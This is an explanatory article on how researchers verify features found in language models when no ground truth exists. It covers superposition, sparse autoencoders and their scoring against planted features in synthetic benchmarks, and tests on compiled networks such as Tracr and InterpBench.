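# Verifying features in language models without ground truth

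## Features, dictionaries and what counts as ground truth

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network represent and do. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, contains billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. No engineer writes the procedure the trained model follows, and the numbers aren't labeled. Researchers therefore look for patterns inside the network and propose what each one represents, such as a famous bridge or a mistake in a computer program. A property that a network supposedly represents in this way is usually called a *feature*.

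Such a reading is fairly easy to check when somebody already knows the answer. An experimenter who builds a small network around features they chose has *ground truth*, meaning knowledge of the features or the algorithm that does not come from the method under test. Nobody has it for a *production model*, a large language model that a company trains for general use. What would count as ground truth for a production model depends on what a researcher is claiming, and understanding those claims requires a few ideas about how networks store information.

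### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each layer of the network, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called its *activation*. A list of *m* numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a space with *m* dimensions, so an activation has a direction and a length.

Many neurons, the units in a network that each output a single number, do not seem to stand for just one thing. A well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treated features as directions, which may span many neurons, rather than as single neurons. Part of the evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that networks learn for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding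 the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

The general form of this idea is the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that an activation *x* is approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_d f_d$$

where each $f_j$ is a fixed direction belonging to one feature and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature in the current text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find two commitments in it: combining concepts means adding their vectors, and a more intense concept means a longer vector. A weak version holds that some concepts behave like this, a strong version that all of them do, and researchers have already found models for which the strong version is false. Even a claim about a single concept needs more detail than it usually gets. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*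 (2026), it is well defined only for a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

The number of features *d* in the sum can exceed the number of dimensions *m*. Only *m* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *m*. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This causes interference, in which a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five,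 with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller case to show why rarity matters. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each is the direction for one feature. The dot product of any two, a measure of how far they point the same way, is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, the activation is $2f_1$, where $f_1$ is the first arrow. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative numbers to zero (ReLU) leaves 2, 0 and 0, which is exactly right, even though the activation represents three features with only two numbers. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the results are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no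 method can tell this case from one in which nothing is active. But if each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, two or more of them coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000.

How much real language models rely on superposition is less settled than it seemed in 2022. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both results concern neurons, but much of the work on learned features studies the *residual stream*, the running total to which every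 layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, rejects superposition for neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large unknown set, one can try to infer the set from a great many activations. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version with two layers. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a large number of unit values:

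$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned list of weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. Unit *i* stays at zero unless the weighted sum plus the offset is positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whichever units are active:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit *i*, and *c* is a constant vector. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the loss, an average over many tokens of

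$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared reconstruction error on the left is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The sparsity penalty on the right is small when few units are active and their values are small, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every $z_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

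In the example of three arrows in the plane, four units that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct any point perfectly. When one feature is active at a time, reconstruction error alone therefore cannot distinguish this dictionary from one that contains the true $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. But if $f_1$ points right, feature 2 at strength 1 needs the left and up units, with a total penalty of about 1.37λ, whereas a unit along $f_2$ has a penalty of only λ. The penalty therefore favors the true directions here, but it can also favor a wrong one. Suppose that features 1 and 2 always occur together at equal strength. Because $f_1 + f_2$ has length 1, one unit along the sum has a penalty of λ, while two separate units have a total penalty of 2λ. The loss is lower for the merged unit, which matches neither of the features that produced the data.

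The formula does not measure whether a learned direction is a true one or matches a human concept. It also leaves out the model's later layers, so a direction that the model never uses can lower the loss as much as one on which its output depends. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that minimizing both terms will align the learned directions $d_i$ with the true directions $f_j$.

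Many researchers call the units of the autoencoder *latents*, because a unit is only a candidate for a feature. Usage is loose, however. Templeton and colleagues call the units themselves features, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" without committing firmly to any.

Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, brought the method to a production model. Earlier dictionaries came from much smaller networks, and Anthropic's own previous effort had used a model with a single layer. In May 2024 the company published three dictionaries for the version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in production, all from the residual stream halfway through the model. Many latents in the larger two were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

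| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. It was harder to tell whether the dictionaries were good. The paper uses the loss as a proxy for quality but says that "it isn't really clear what the 'ground truth' objective is".

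### Three claims about one latent

One latent in the smallest of these dictionaries activated on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program. Templeton and colleagues found that it also activated on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Calling this latent the model's code-error feature combines claims that need quite different evidence.

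The claim that *the latent fires on code errors* is about which inputs make $z_i$ positive. Ground truth would be an independent record of which texts contain code errors. A researcher could compare this record with the latent's activations, which can be computed exactly. A full comparison would measure both specificity (whether an error is present when the latent fires) and sensitivity (whether the latent fires when an error is present). For several other latents, Templeton and colleagues had a second Anthropic model grade specificity on a scale from 0 to 3. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. These obstacles are practical, at least for concepts that people can define. But we learn little about the language model from a correct claim of this kind, because the latent belongs to the autoencoder and an arbitrary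 direction will also fire on something. A match shows only that information about code errors is present in the activation.

*The model uses it to decide how to continue the code.* Templeton and colleagues stated that the firing pattern could not show this, and ran separate experiments in which they changed the latent's value inside the running model. When they fixed it at three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they fixed it at minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model produced the output that the code would have given without the bug. Ground truth for a claim about use would be knowledge of which later parts of the model read the direction, what they compute from it, and how the output would change under untested conditions. Someone who sets a small network's weights by hand has that knowledge, but an intervention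 on a production model shows only the effect of one change on the prompts the researcher chose.

*The direction is a unit of the model's computation.* This claim means that the model computes with a single variable for code errors, and that the latent's direction is that variable. It could be false even if the latent fires on code errors and changing it alters the output. For example, a model might have separate variables for misspelled names, wrong types and division by zero. A latent along the sum of their directions would fire on all three, and amplifying it might well produce an error message. Templeton and colleagues suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet has many features for different kinds of code error. Ground truth would be a list of the variables the model computes with, and it would have to come from a source other than the dictionary.

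In a toy model, the experimenter writes that list, but no list exists for a production model, and researchers disagree about what sort of thing should be on one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) go further and treat neurons as units of computation that are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. An advantage of neurons as candidates is that they are parts of the network, whereas latents come from a second training run.

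Shi and colleagues offer a finer scale with six levels of claim. At the first level, an activation carries some information about a feature. At the second, a decoder can read the feature's value to a stated accuracy. The third level is identifying the feature's direction. At the fourth, replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's behavior unchanged. At the fifth, an intervention changes behavior through the claimed pathway. At the sixth, an account correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Evidence about firing belongs near the bottom of the scale, the claim about units needs at least the third level, and claims about use belong at the top two. Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting those below it. A feature's value can be readable even when its direction cannot be identified, and a reconstruction can preserve behavior without reproducing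 the original computation.

### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. *Decomposition* breaks the network into simpler parts, for example by training a sparse autoencoder. *Description* proposes what a part does, for example by reading the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and labeling it "code errors". *Validation* tests whether the description makes correct predictions about the network. If it does not, the researcher revises the description or decomposes the network differently. A description is a hypothesis until it passes validation, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

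Validation needs evidence from outside the other two steps because those steps produce a result whether or not there is anything to find. Training returns a dictionary for any set of activations, and a person or language model reading a latent's top examples can usually find a theme. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which arbitrarily chosen directions had plausible explanations. They also cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis picked out regions in a dead salmon that seemed to predict human emotions. The paper reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of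 networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

A check that reuses the same material repeats the original errors. If a researcher names a latent after its top twenty texts and confirms the name on the next twenty, any quirk of the dataset affects both the name and the check. A better check tests the description on cases where it could fail. Testing the code-error latent on a misspelling in English prose did this, and ruled out the idea that the latent was a general typo detector. The interventions on Claude 3 Sonnet were independent in another way, because Templeton and colleagues had based their descriptions on texts in which a latent was active and then, for several latents, intervened on texts in which it was inactive. This is a real test of the description but a much weaker test of the decomposition, because the experimenter still pushes along the direction that the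 dictionary supplied, and another dictionary might supply a different direction with a similar effect. Only ground truth is independent of both the description and the decomposition, and to get it researchers have to build in known features.

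## Checking features that were planted in synthetic data

The easiest way to build in known features is to use synthetic data. An experimenter lists the features, sets how often and how strongly each one occurs, and generates millions of examples. The experimenter can then compare whatever a method finds with the list.

### A network whose directions are readable

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) uses synthetic data whose features are known in advance. Each input is a vector *x* with *n* entries, and each entry is one feature. Entry *i* is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which weights its error in the loss. This setup reflects three guesses about real data: most features are rare, features outnumber a network's neurons, and some features matter more than others.

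The network has to squeeze the *n* numbers into a smaller number *m* and then restore them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

*W* is a grid of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns, $W^\top$ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, *h* is the compressed activation, and *b* is a list of offsets. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize the squared differences between $x_i$ and $x'_i$, each multiplied by $I_i$.

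Multiplying *W* by *x* means adding up the columns of *W*, each weighted by the matching entry of *x*:

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n$$

This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, so the column $W_i$ is the direction of feature *i*. If only feature 3 is active, at strength 1, then *h* is exactly $W_3$. The output uses the same columns, because entry *i* of $W^\top h$ is the dot product of $W_i$ and *h*. Elhage and colleagues reused *W* partly because a separate output matrix would give each feature one direction for writing it into *h* and another for reading it out, making it ambiguous which was the feature's direction.

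The product $W^\top W$ shows what training did with the planted features. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the columns, which are close to 1 for features that the network represents and close to 0 for features that it has dropped. The other entries measure interference, as the dot products between different features' directions. The diagonal matters for scoring because a planted feature may not reach the activation. When the five features in two dimensions are common, three of the columns shrink to nearly zero, so a method that finds only two features in *h* is right.

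Suppose the features are rare and the columns form a pentagon, each with length 1. Neighboring columns are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and the rest are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the other four. Slightly longer columns can make up for the lost strength.

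The ReLU is essential here. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without it, and because every overlap between features added to the loss, representing more features than there were dimensions never reduced the loss. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so they add nothing to the loss while only one feature is active. Two features can then share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the network fails only when both are active at once.

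### Hiding the answer from a method

The columns of *W* are the feature directions in this network, so an experimenter can test a method by giving it only the activations and checking whether it recovers those columns. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an early test of this kind in 2022. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built a toy dataset of activations and trained a simple autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on it. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which reproduced the toy result, the technique worked on the simulated data but ran into difficulties on real models.

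Many later tests leave out the network as well. A program draws a random direction for each feature, decides which features are active in each example and how strongly, and adds up the scaled directions to produce activations. Testing thousands of features this way takes little compute. But no later layers process the activations, so the experiment can check whether a latent has the right direction and fires at the right times, but not whether a model uses it.

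The comparison starts with *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A dictionary is an unordered set, so the experimenter must also decide which latent to compare with which feature. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). For true directions $f_i$ and learned directions $d_j$ it is

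$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|f_i \cdot d_j|}{\lVert f_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Here *M* is a one-to-one matching between features and latents, and *n* is the size of the smaller set. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the matching with the highest total.

Take true features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, and a dictionary with latents at 10, 120 and 210 degrees. The absolute cosines are:

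| True feature | Latent at 10° | Latent at 120° | Latent at 210° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.985 | 0.500 | 0.866 |
| 120° | 0.342 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 240° | 0.643 | 0.500 | 0.866 |

The best matching runs down the diagonal. Its cosines are 0.985, 1 and 0.866, and their average gives an MCC of 0.950.

That score overstates the dictionary's quality, since one latent is off by 30 degrees. The formula also ignores sign because it takes an absolute value. The latent at 210 degrees gets the same score for the feature at 0 degrees as for the one at 240 degrees, although it points almost the opposite way from the feature at 0. Song and colleagues took the measure from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals, but in a sparse autoencoder whose latents are never negative, a flipped direction is an error.

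Some studies skip one-to-one matching and compare each true feature with its nearest latent, which can count one latent twice. If two features lie at 0 and 20 degrees and the latents at 10 and 100 degrees, each feature has a latent within 10 degrees of it, and the average cosine similarity is 0.985. One-to-one matching assigns that latent to only one feature, and the MCC falls to 0.579.

How strongly a given cosine indicates a match also depends on the number of dimensions. In a plane, a random latent is often fairly close to some planted feature. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. Even the closest of 3,200 random latents has a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature, so a cosine of 0.8 is strong evidence of a match.

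### Good reconstructions from wrong directions

Recovery can be excellent in a small, well-matched test. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 16 latents. They compared the standard design with *TopK*, which replaces the sparsity penalty by keeping the *k* largest latent values and setting the rest to zero. With *k* set to the true value of 3, TopK reached an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design.

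Korznikov and colleagues made the problem much harder by planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They noted that earlier synthetic studies had typically planted about twice as many features as dimensions, while autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They drew the feature directions at random, and each feature is active independently of the others, with an average of 20 active per example. In one version of the data, all features have the same firing rate, 1 in 160. In the other, the rates have a long tail, from about 1 in 16 down to about 1 in 316,000.

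They tested TopK and three other designs. *BatchTopK* applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of examples at once, so some examples can use more latents than others. *JumpReLU* gives each latent a learned threshold and sets values below it to zero. *Matryoshka* requires nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the smallest portion to learn general features. Every autoencoder had the advantage of being set to the true numbers of features, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

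When all features fired at equal rates, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a matching latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. With long-tailed firing rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

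An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on average in this test while missing nearly all the planted features, for two reasons. First, each activation is a list of only 100 numbers, which the autoencoder approximates by choosing about 20 directions out of 3,200 and a strength for each. There are so many such combinations that a wrong one often comes fairly close. Second, in the long-tailed version, the recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, and the firing rates imply that the most frequent 8% of features supply about 55% of all activity.

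A reconstruction that explains 67% of the variance is poor here, because the data contains no noise and the true directions at their true strengths would explain all of it. The three failing autoencoders had plainly settled on a poor solution, but an analyst can see this only by comparing them with the true dictionary. On a real model, nobody knows how much variance the best dictionary of a given size would explain. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%. That doesn't make them wrong, but the figure can't be used to rule out this kind of failure.

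Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't recommend TopK on that basis. They call its advantage an artifact of the simplified setup, because on a real language model, TopK autoencoders with partly random weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### Recovery depends on the recipe

Later results support their caution about TopK. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the recipe systematically. They used 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per example, and combined four dictionary sizes with four degrees of imbalance in the firing rates, for 16 settings in all. Each autoencoder again had as many latents as there were true features. With equal rates, the average cosine after one-to-one matching was:

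| True features | Standard design | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

Both designs succeed at the top of the table and fail at the bottom, where the TopK score is not far above the score for random directions. In between, the standard design scores higher, the reverse of what Song and colleagues found in 8 dimensions. Making the firing rates more unequal also lowered recovery. Choi and colleagues think this sensitivity may explain why some earlier synthetic studies reported success and others failure, and they say it is unclear which setting best reflects real activations.

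They also traced part of the problem to the encoder, which has to compute all the strengths in a single step. With 3,072 features, the standard autoencoder had nearly perfect directions, but its latent values correlated with the true strengths at only 0.833. Keeping the directions fixed and searching for the best strengths separately for each example raised the correlation to 0.975. With 12,288 features, the same change only raised the correlation from 0.157 to 0.168, because the directions were wrong.

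The paper's own method therefore drops the encoder. For each example, it searches for the sparse set of strengths that best reconstructs the activation with the current dictionary. It then adjusts those strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would make them too small, and uses the result to improve the dictionary. An extra penalty applies when latents that are active together point in nearly the same direction. This method recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the right answer, and the failures in the table were due to the autoencoders.

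Choi and colleagues then applied the method to two small language models and two vision models. With no list of true features to compare against, they checked whether separate training runs produced the same dictionary. The average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.84, higher than for the older designs but clearly lower than the recovery on synthetic data. The runs should have agreed almost completely if real activations resembled one of the 16 synthetic settings and the dictionary was the right size. Either the size was wrong or real activations differ from the synthetic ones in ways that reduce agreement between runs. The paper's possible explanations include a larger number of concepts, more extreme differences in frequency, and activations that aren't sparse sums of directions.

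### SynthSAEBench

The features in these recipes occur independently, but in language, a text that mentions a golden retriever also mentions a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a standard benchmark that adds such structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. It arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. Random correlations link features across the whole set, and firing rates follow a long-tailed distribution.

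The benchmark scores when a latent fires as well as its direction. It pairs each latent with the true feature whose direction is most similar and treats the latent as a detector for that feature. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The *F1 score* combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. If a feature occurs 100 times and the latent fires 120 times, 90 of them correctly, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure for the rarest features, because a latent that never fired would be right almost all the time, even though its F1 would be zero.

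Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million examples. The best, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. They also trained *supervised probes*, simple classifiers trained on labeled examples to detect a feature, which reached 0.974. This shows that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to detect these features very accurately. But the comparison is not quite even, because the probes covered the 4,096 most frequent features and had a detection threshold tuned for each one, while an autoencoder's score covers whichever features its latents happen to match.

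Using more latents per example raised the autoencoders' recall but lowered their precision, so no setting gave both high recall and high precision. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 but improved reconstruction for most designs, probably because the autoencoders merged correlated features into one latent, as in the three-arrow example.

One of the five designs, an autoencoder based on *Matching Pursuit*, has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it has picked *k* latents. It had the best reconstruction of the five but poor MCC and F1 scores. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. More overlap made reconstruction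 worse for every other design but better for Matching Pursuit, even as its match with the true features got worse. Each step takes whatever direction best fits the remainder, and when many directions overlap, one of them usually fits by accident.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that a more flexible way of choosing latents can easily overfit. But the method of Choi and colleagues, which also searches for the best combination of latents for every example, recovered nearly all the planted features, which suggests that flexibility doesn't always cause overfitting. Their test was easier in other respects, with independent features and a dictionary of the right size, so both results may hold.

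Rankings on the benchmark also depend on how researchers train the autoencoders. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it with the settings from their own experiment, TopK came first, with an average nearest-latent cosine of 0.644 or 0.825 depending on *k*, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.309 or 0.375. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka the best of their five designs, but they had modified its training to reduce the number of dead latents, and their five did not include plain TopK. Researchers can use known features to grade a particular trained dictionary exactly, but conclusions about its design also depend on how well they tuned it.

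MCC averages over the smaller set, here the autoencoder's 4,096 latents, so an autoencoder could get a perfect score while having no latent for 12,288 of the features. The benchmark's designers made the dictionary too small on purpose, because they believe autoencoders for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

### What success and failure on planted features can show

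Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the synthetic data is built to satisfy that assumption. They argue that a method that fails on this data has little chance of working on a real language model, where the assumption may be false and other complications are likely.

Every feature in the benchmark is a direction, and the autoencoders still make mistakes. This is a good argument against a common defense of autoencoders, that they fail on language models because the features there aren't really directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training rather than the linear representation hypothesis. That does not follow, because the experiment shows that the autoencoders have a problem of their own, but the hypothesis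 could also be wrong.

The argument also depends on the synthetic data being no harder than real data, and in some ways it may be harder. One source of difficulty is interference between features. If *k* random features of equal strength are active in *m* dimensions, a reading along the direction of an inactive feature varies around zero by about $\sqrt{k/m}$ of that strength. This comes to 0.45 for the data of Korznikov and colleagues, 0.28 for that of Choi and colleagues and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues use independent features and argue that a more realistic setting could only make recovery more difficult. This is true if one only adds correlations, but the interference in their data is severe, and a real model may have much less.

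SynthSAEBench may be more crowded than a real language model. On average, each of its directions has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce a similar overlap in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with roughly 2,000 dimensions. They also calculate that even ten trillion random directions would overlap less than this in a space of 6,000 or more dimensions. Trained networks may also arrange their features to interfere less than randomly placed ones would. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together often took perpendicular directions, which removes interference where it would do the most harm. The benchmark spreads its directions apart without regard to which features occur together. A method's failure on planted features is therefore serious evidence against it, but not proof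 that it would fail on a language model.

Recovering a planted list of features proves less than failing to recover it. Success shows that a method works on activations of that kind, but nobody knows whether a language model's activations are of that kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the amount of hierarchy or the degree of superposition, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over from their toy networks to real models, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns.

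Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their recipe by pointing out that it reproduces several effects from work on language models. Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on those tests. Supervised probes beat autoencoders at detecting concepts. Using more latents per example raises recall but lowers precision, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. This agreement is a reason to take the benchmark seriously for trying out new designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses the benchmark's known features to check the scores that researchers rely on for real models.

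The agreement is much weaker evidence that the planted features resemble real ones. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy, the broad ranking of the designs stayed the same, so we can't use the same ranking on a language model to infer which correlations, rates or hierarchy that model has. Synthetic data with a quite different structure might also favor the same designs.

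A synthetic result carries over more securely when it predicts something that researchers can measure in a real model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why some dictionaries are full of dead latents. Their explanation is that in some networks the average activation is very large compared with the variation from one input to the next. The encoder's starting weights are random, so about half the latents begin with weights that point away from this average, and if the average is large enough no input can switch them on. From this they derived a formula for the share of latents that are dead at the start:

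$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

Here γ is the size of the average relative to the size of the variation, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *C* is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. The formula gives 16% when γ is 4.26, and the share approaches one half as γ grows.

Simon and colleagues first generated activations with chosen values of γ, and the share of dead latents closely followed the predicted curve. They then measured γ and the dead latents in 454 combinations of real models and layers, including language, vision and protein models, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two. Subtracting the average before training nearly eliminated this kind of failure. They could test the prediction on real networks because counting dead latents requires no list of true features.

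## Checking explanations of small networks with known tasks

Researchers can use synthetic activations to test whether a method finds the right directions, but not whether an explanation of what a network does with those directions is correct. To test an explanation, they need a network whose computation they already know. The most reliable way to get one is to write a program first and derive the network's weights from it.

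### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, whose *heads* move information from one token to another, and small networks called MLPs, which process each token separately. Tracr takes programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these parts. One example program computes the share of tokens, up to and including each position, that are the letter x. For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

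The program first sets a variable, `is_x`, to 1 on every x and 0 elsewhere, then averages it over the positions so far. Tracr works out which values each variable can take, translates the first step into an MLP and the second into an attention head, puts them in order and writes the weights. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of the other variables. The finished network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer.

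Experimenters can score methods that search for *circuits* by running them on a network compiled from a known program and comparing the connections they return with those in the program. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly produces a given behavior. Lindner and colleagues mention that Arthur Conmy and others used Tracr in 2023 to test an automatic circuit finder.

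Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and no superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights frozen. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original marks each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had adjusted only one matrix and penalized departures from the original's layer outputs. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum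 bar rather than a full validation".

### Training a network to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) kept the known programs but set the weights by training. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2.

The training relies on *interchange interventions*, which replace an activation with its value from a different input. Suppose one part of the network should hold `is_x`. The experimenter runs the network on "aaca", records that part's activation, and inserts it while the network processes "xacx". The answers should all become zero, because the inserted activation comes from a text without an x. The same swap in the program produces the correct answers, and training rewards the network for matching them.

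Rewarding only these matches leaves the rest of the network unchecked. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2. One unit could compute that while a second adds *x* to the output and a third subtracts it. Every swap in the first unit would have the right effect, even though the other two also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations outside the intended circuit and penalized any change in the output. They trained each of their main networks until it passed both kinds of test on all the validation inputs.

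Without the extra penalty, parts outside the circuit often influenced the output. With it, swapping those parts' activations or replacing them with their averages had little effect, but setting them to zero did have an effect. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The ground truth also specifies only which head or MLP carries a variable, not which direction inside that component.

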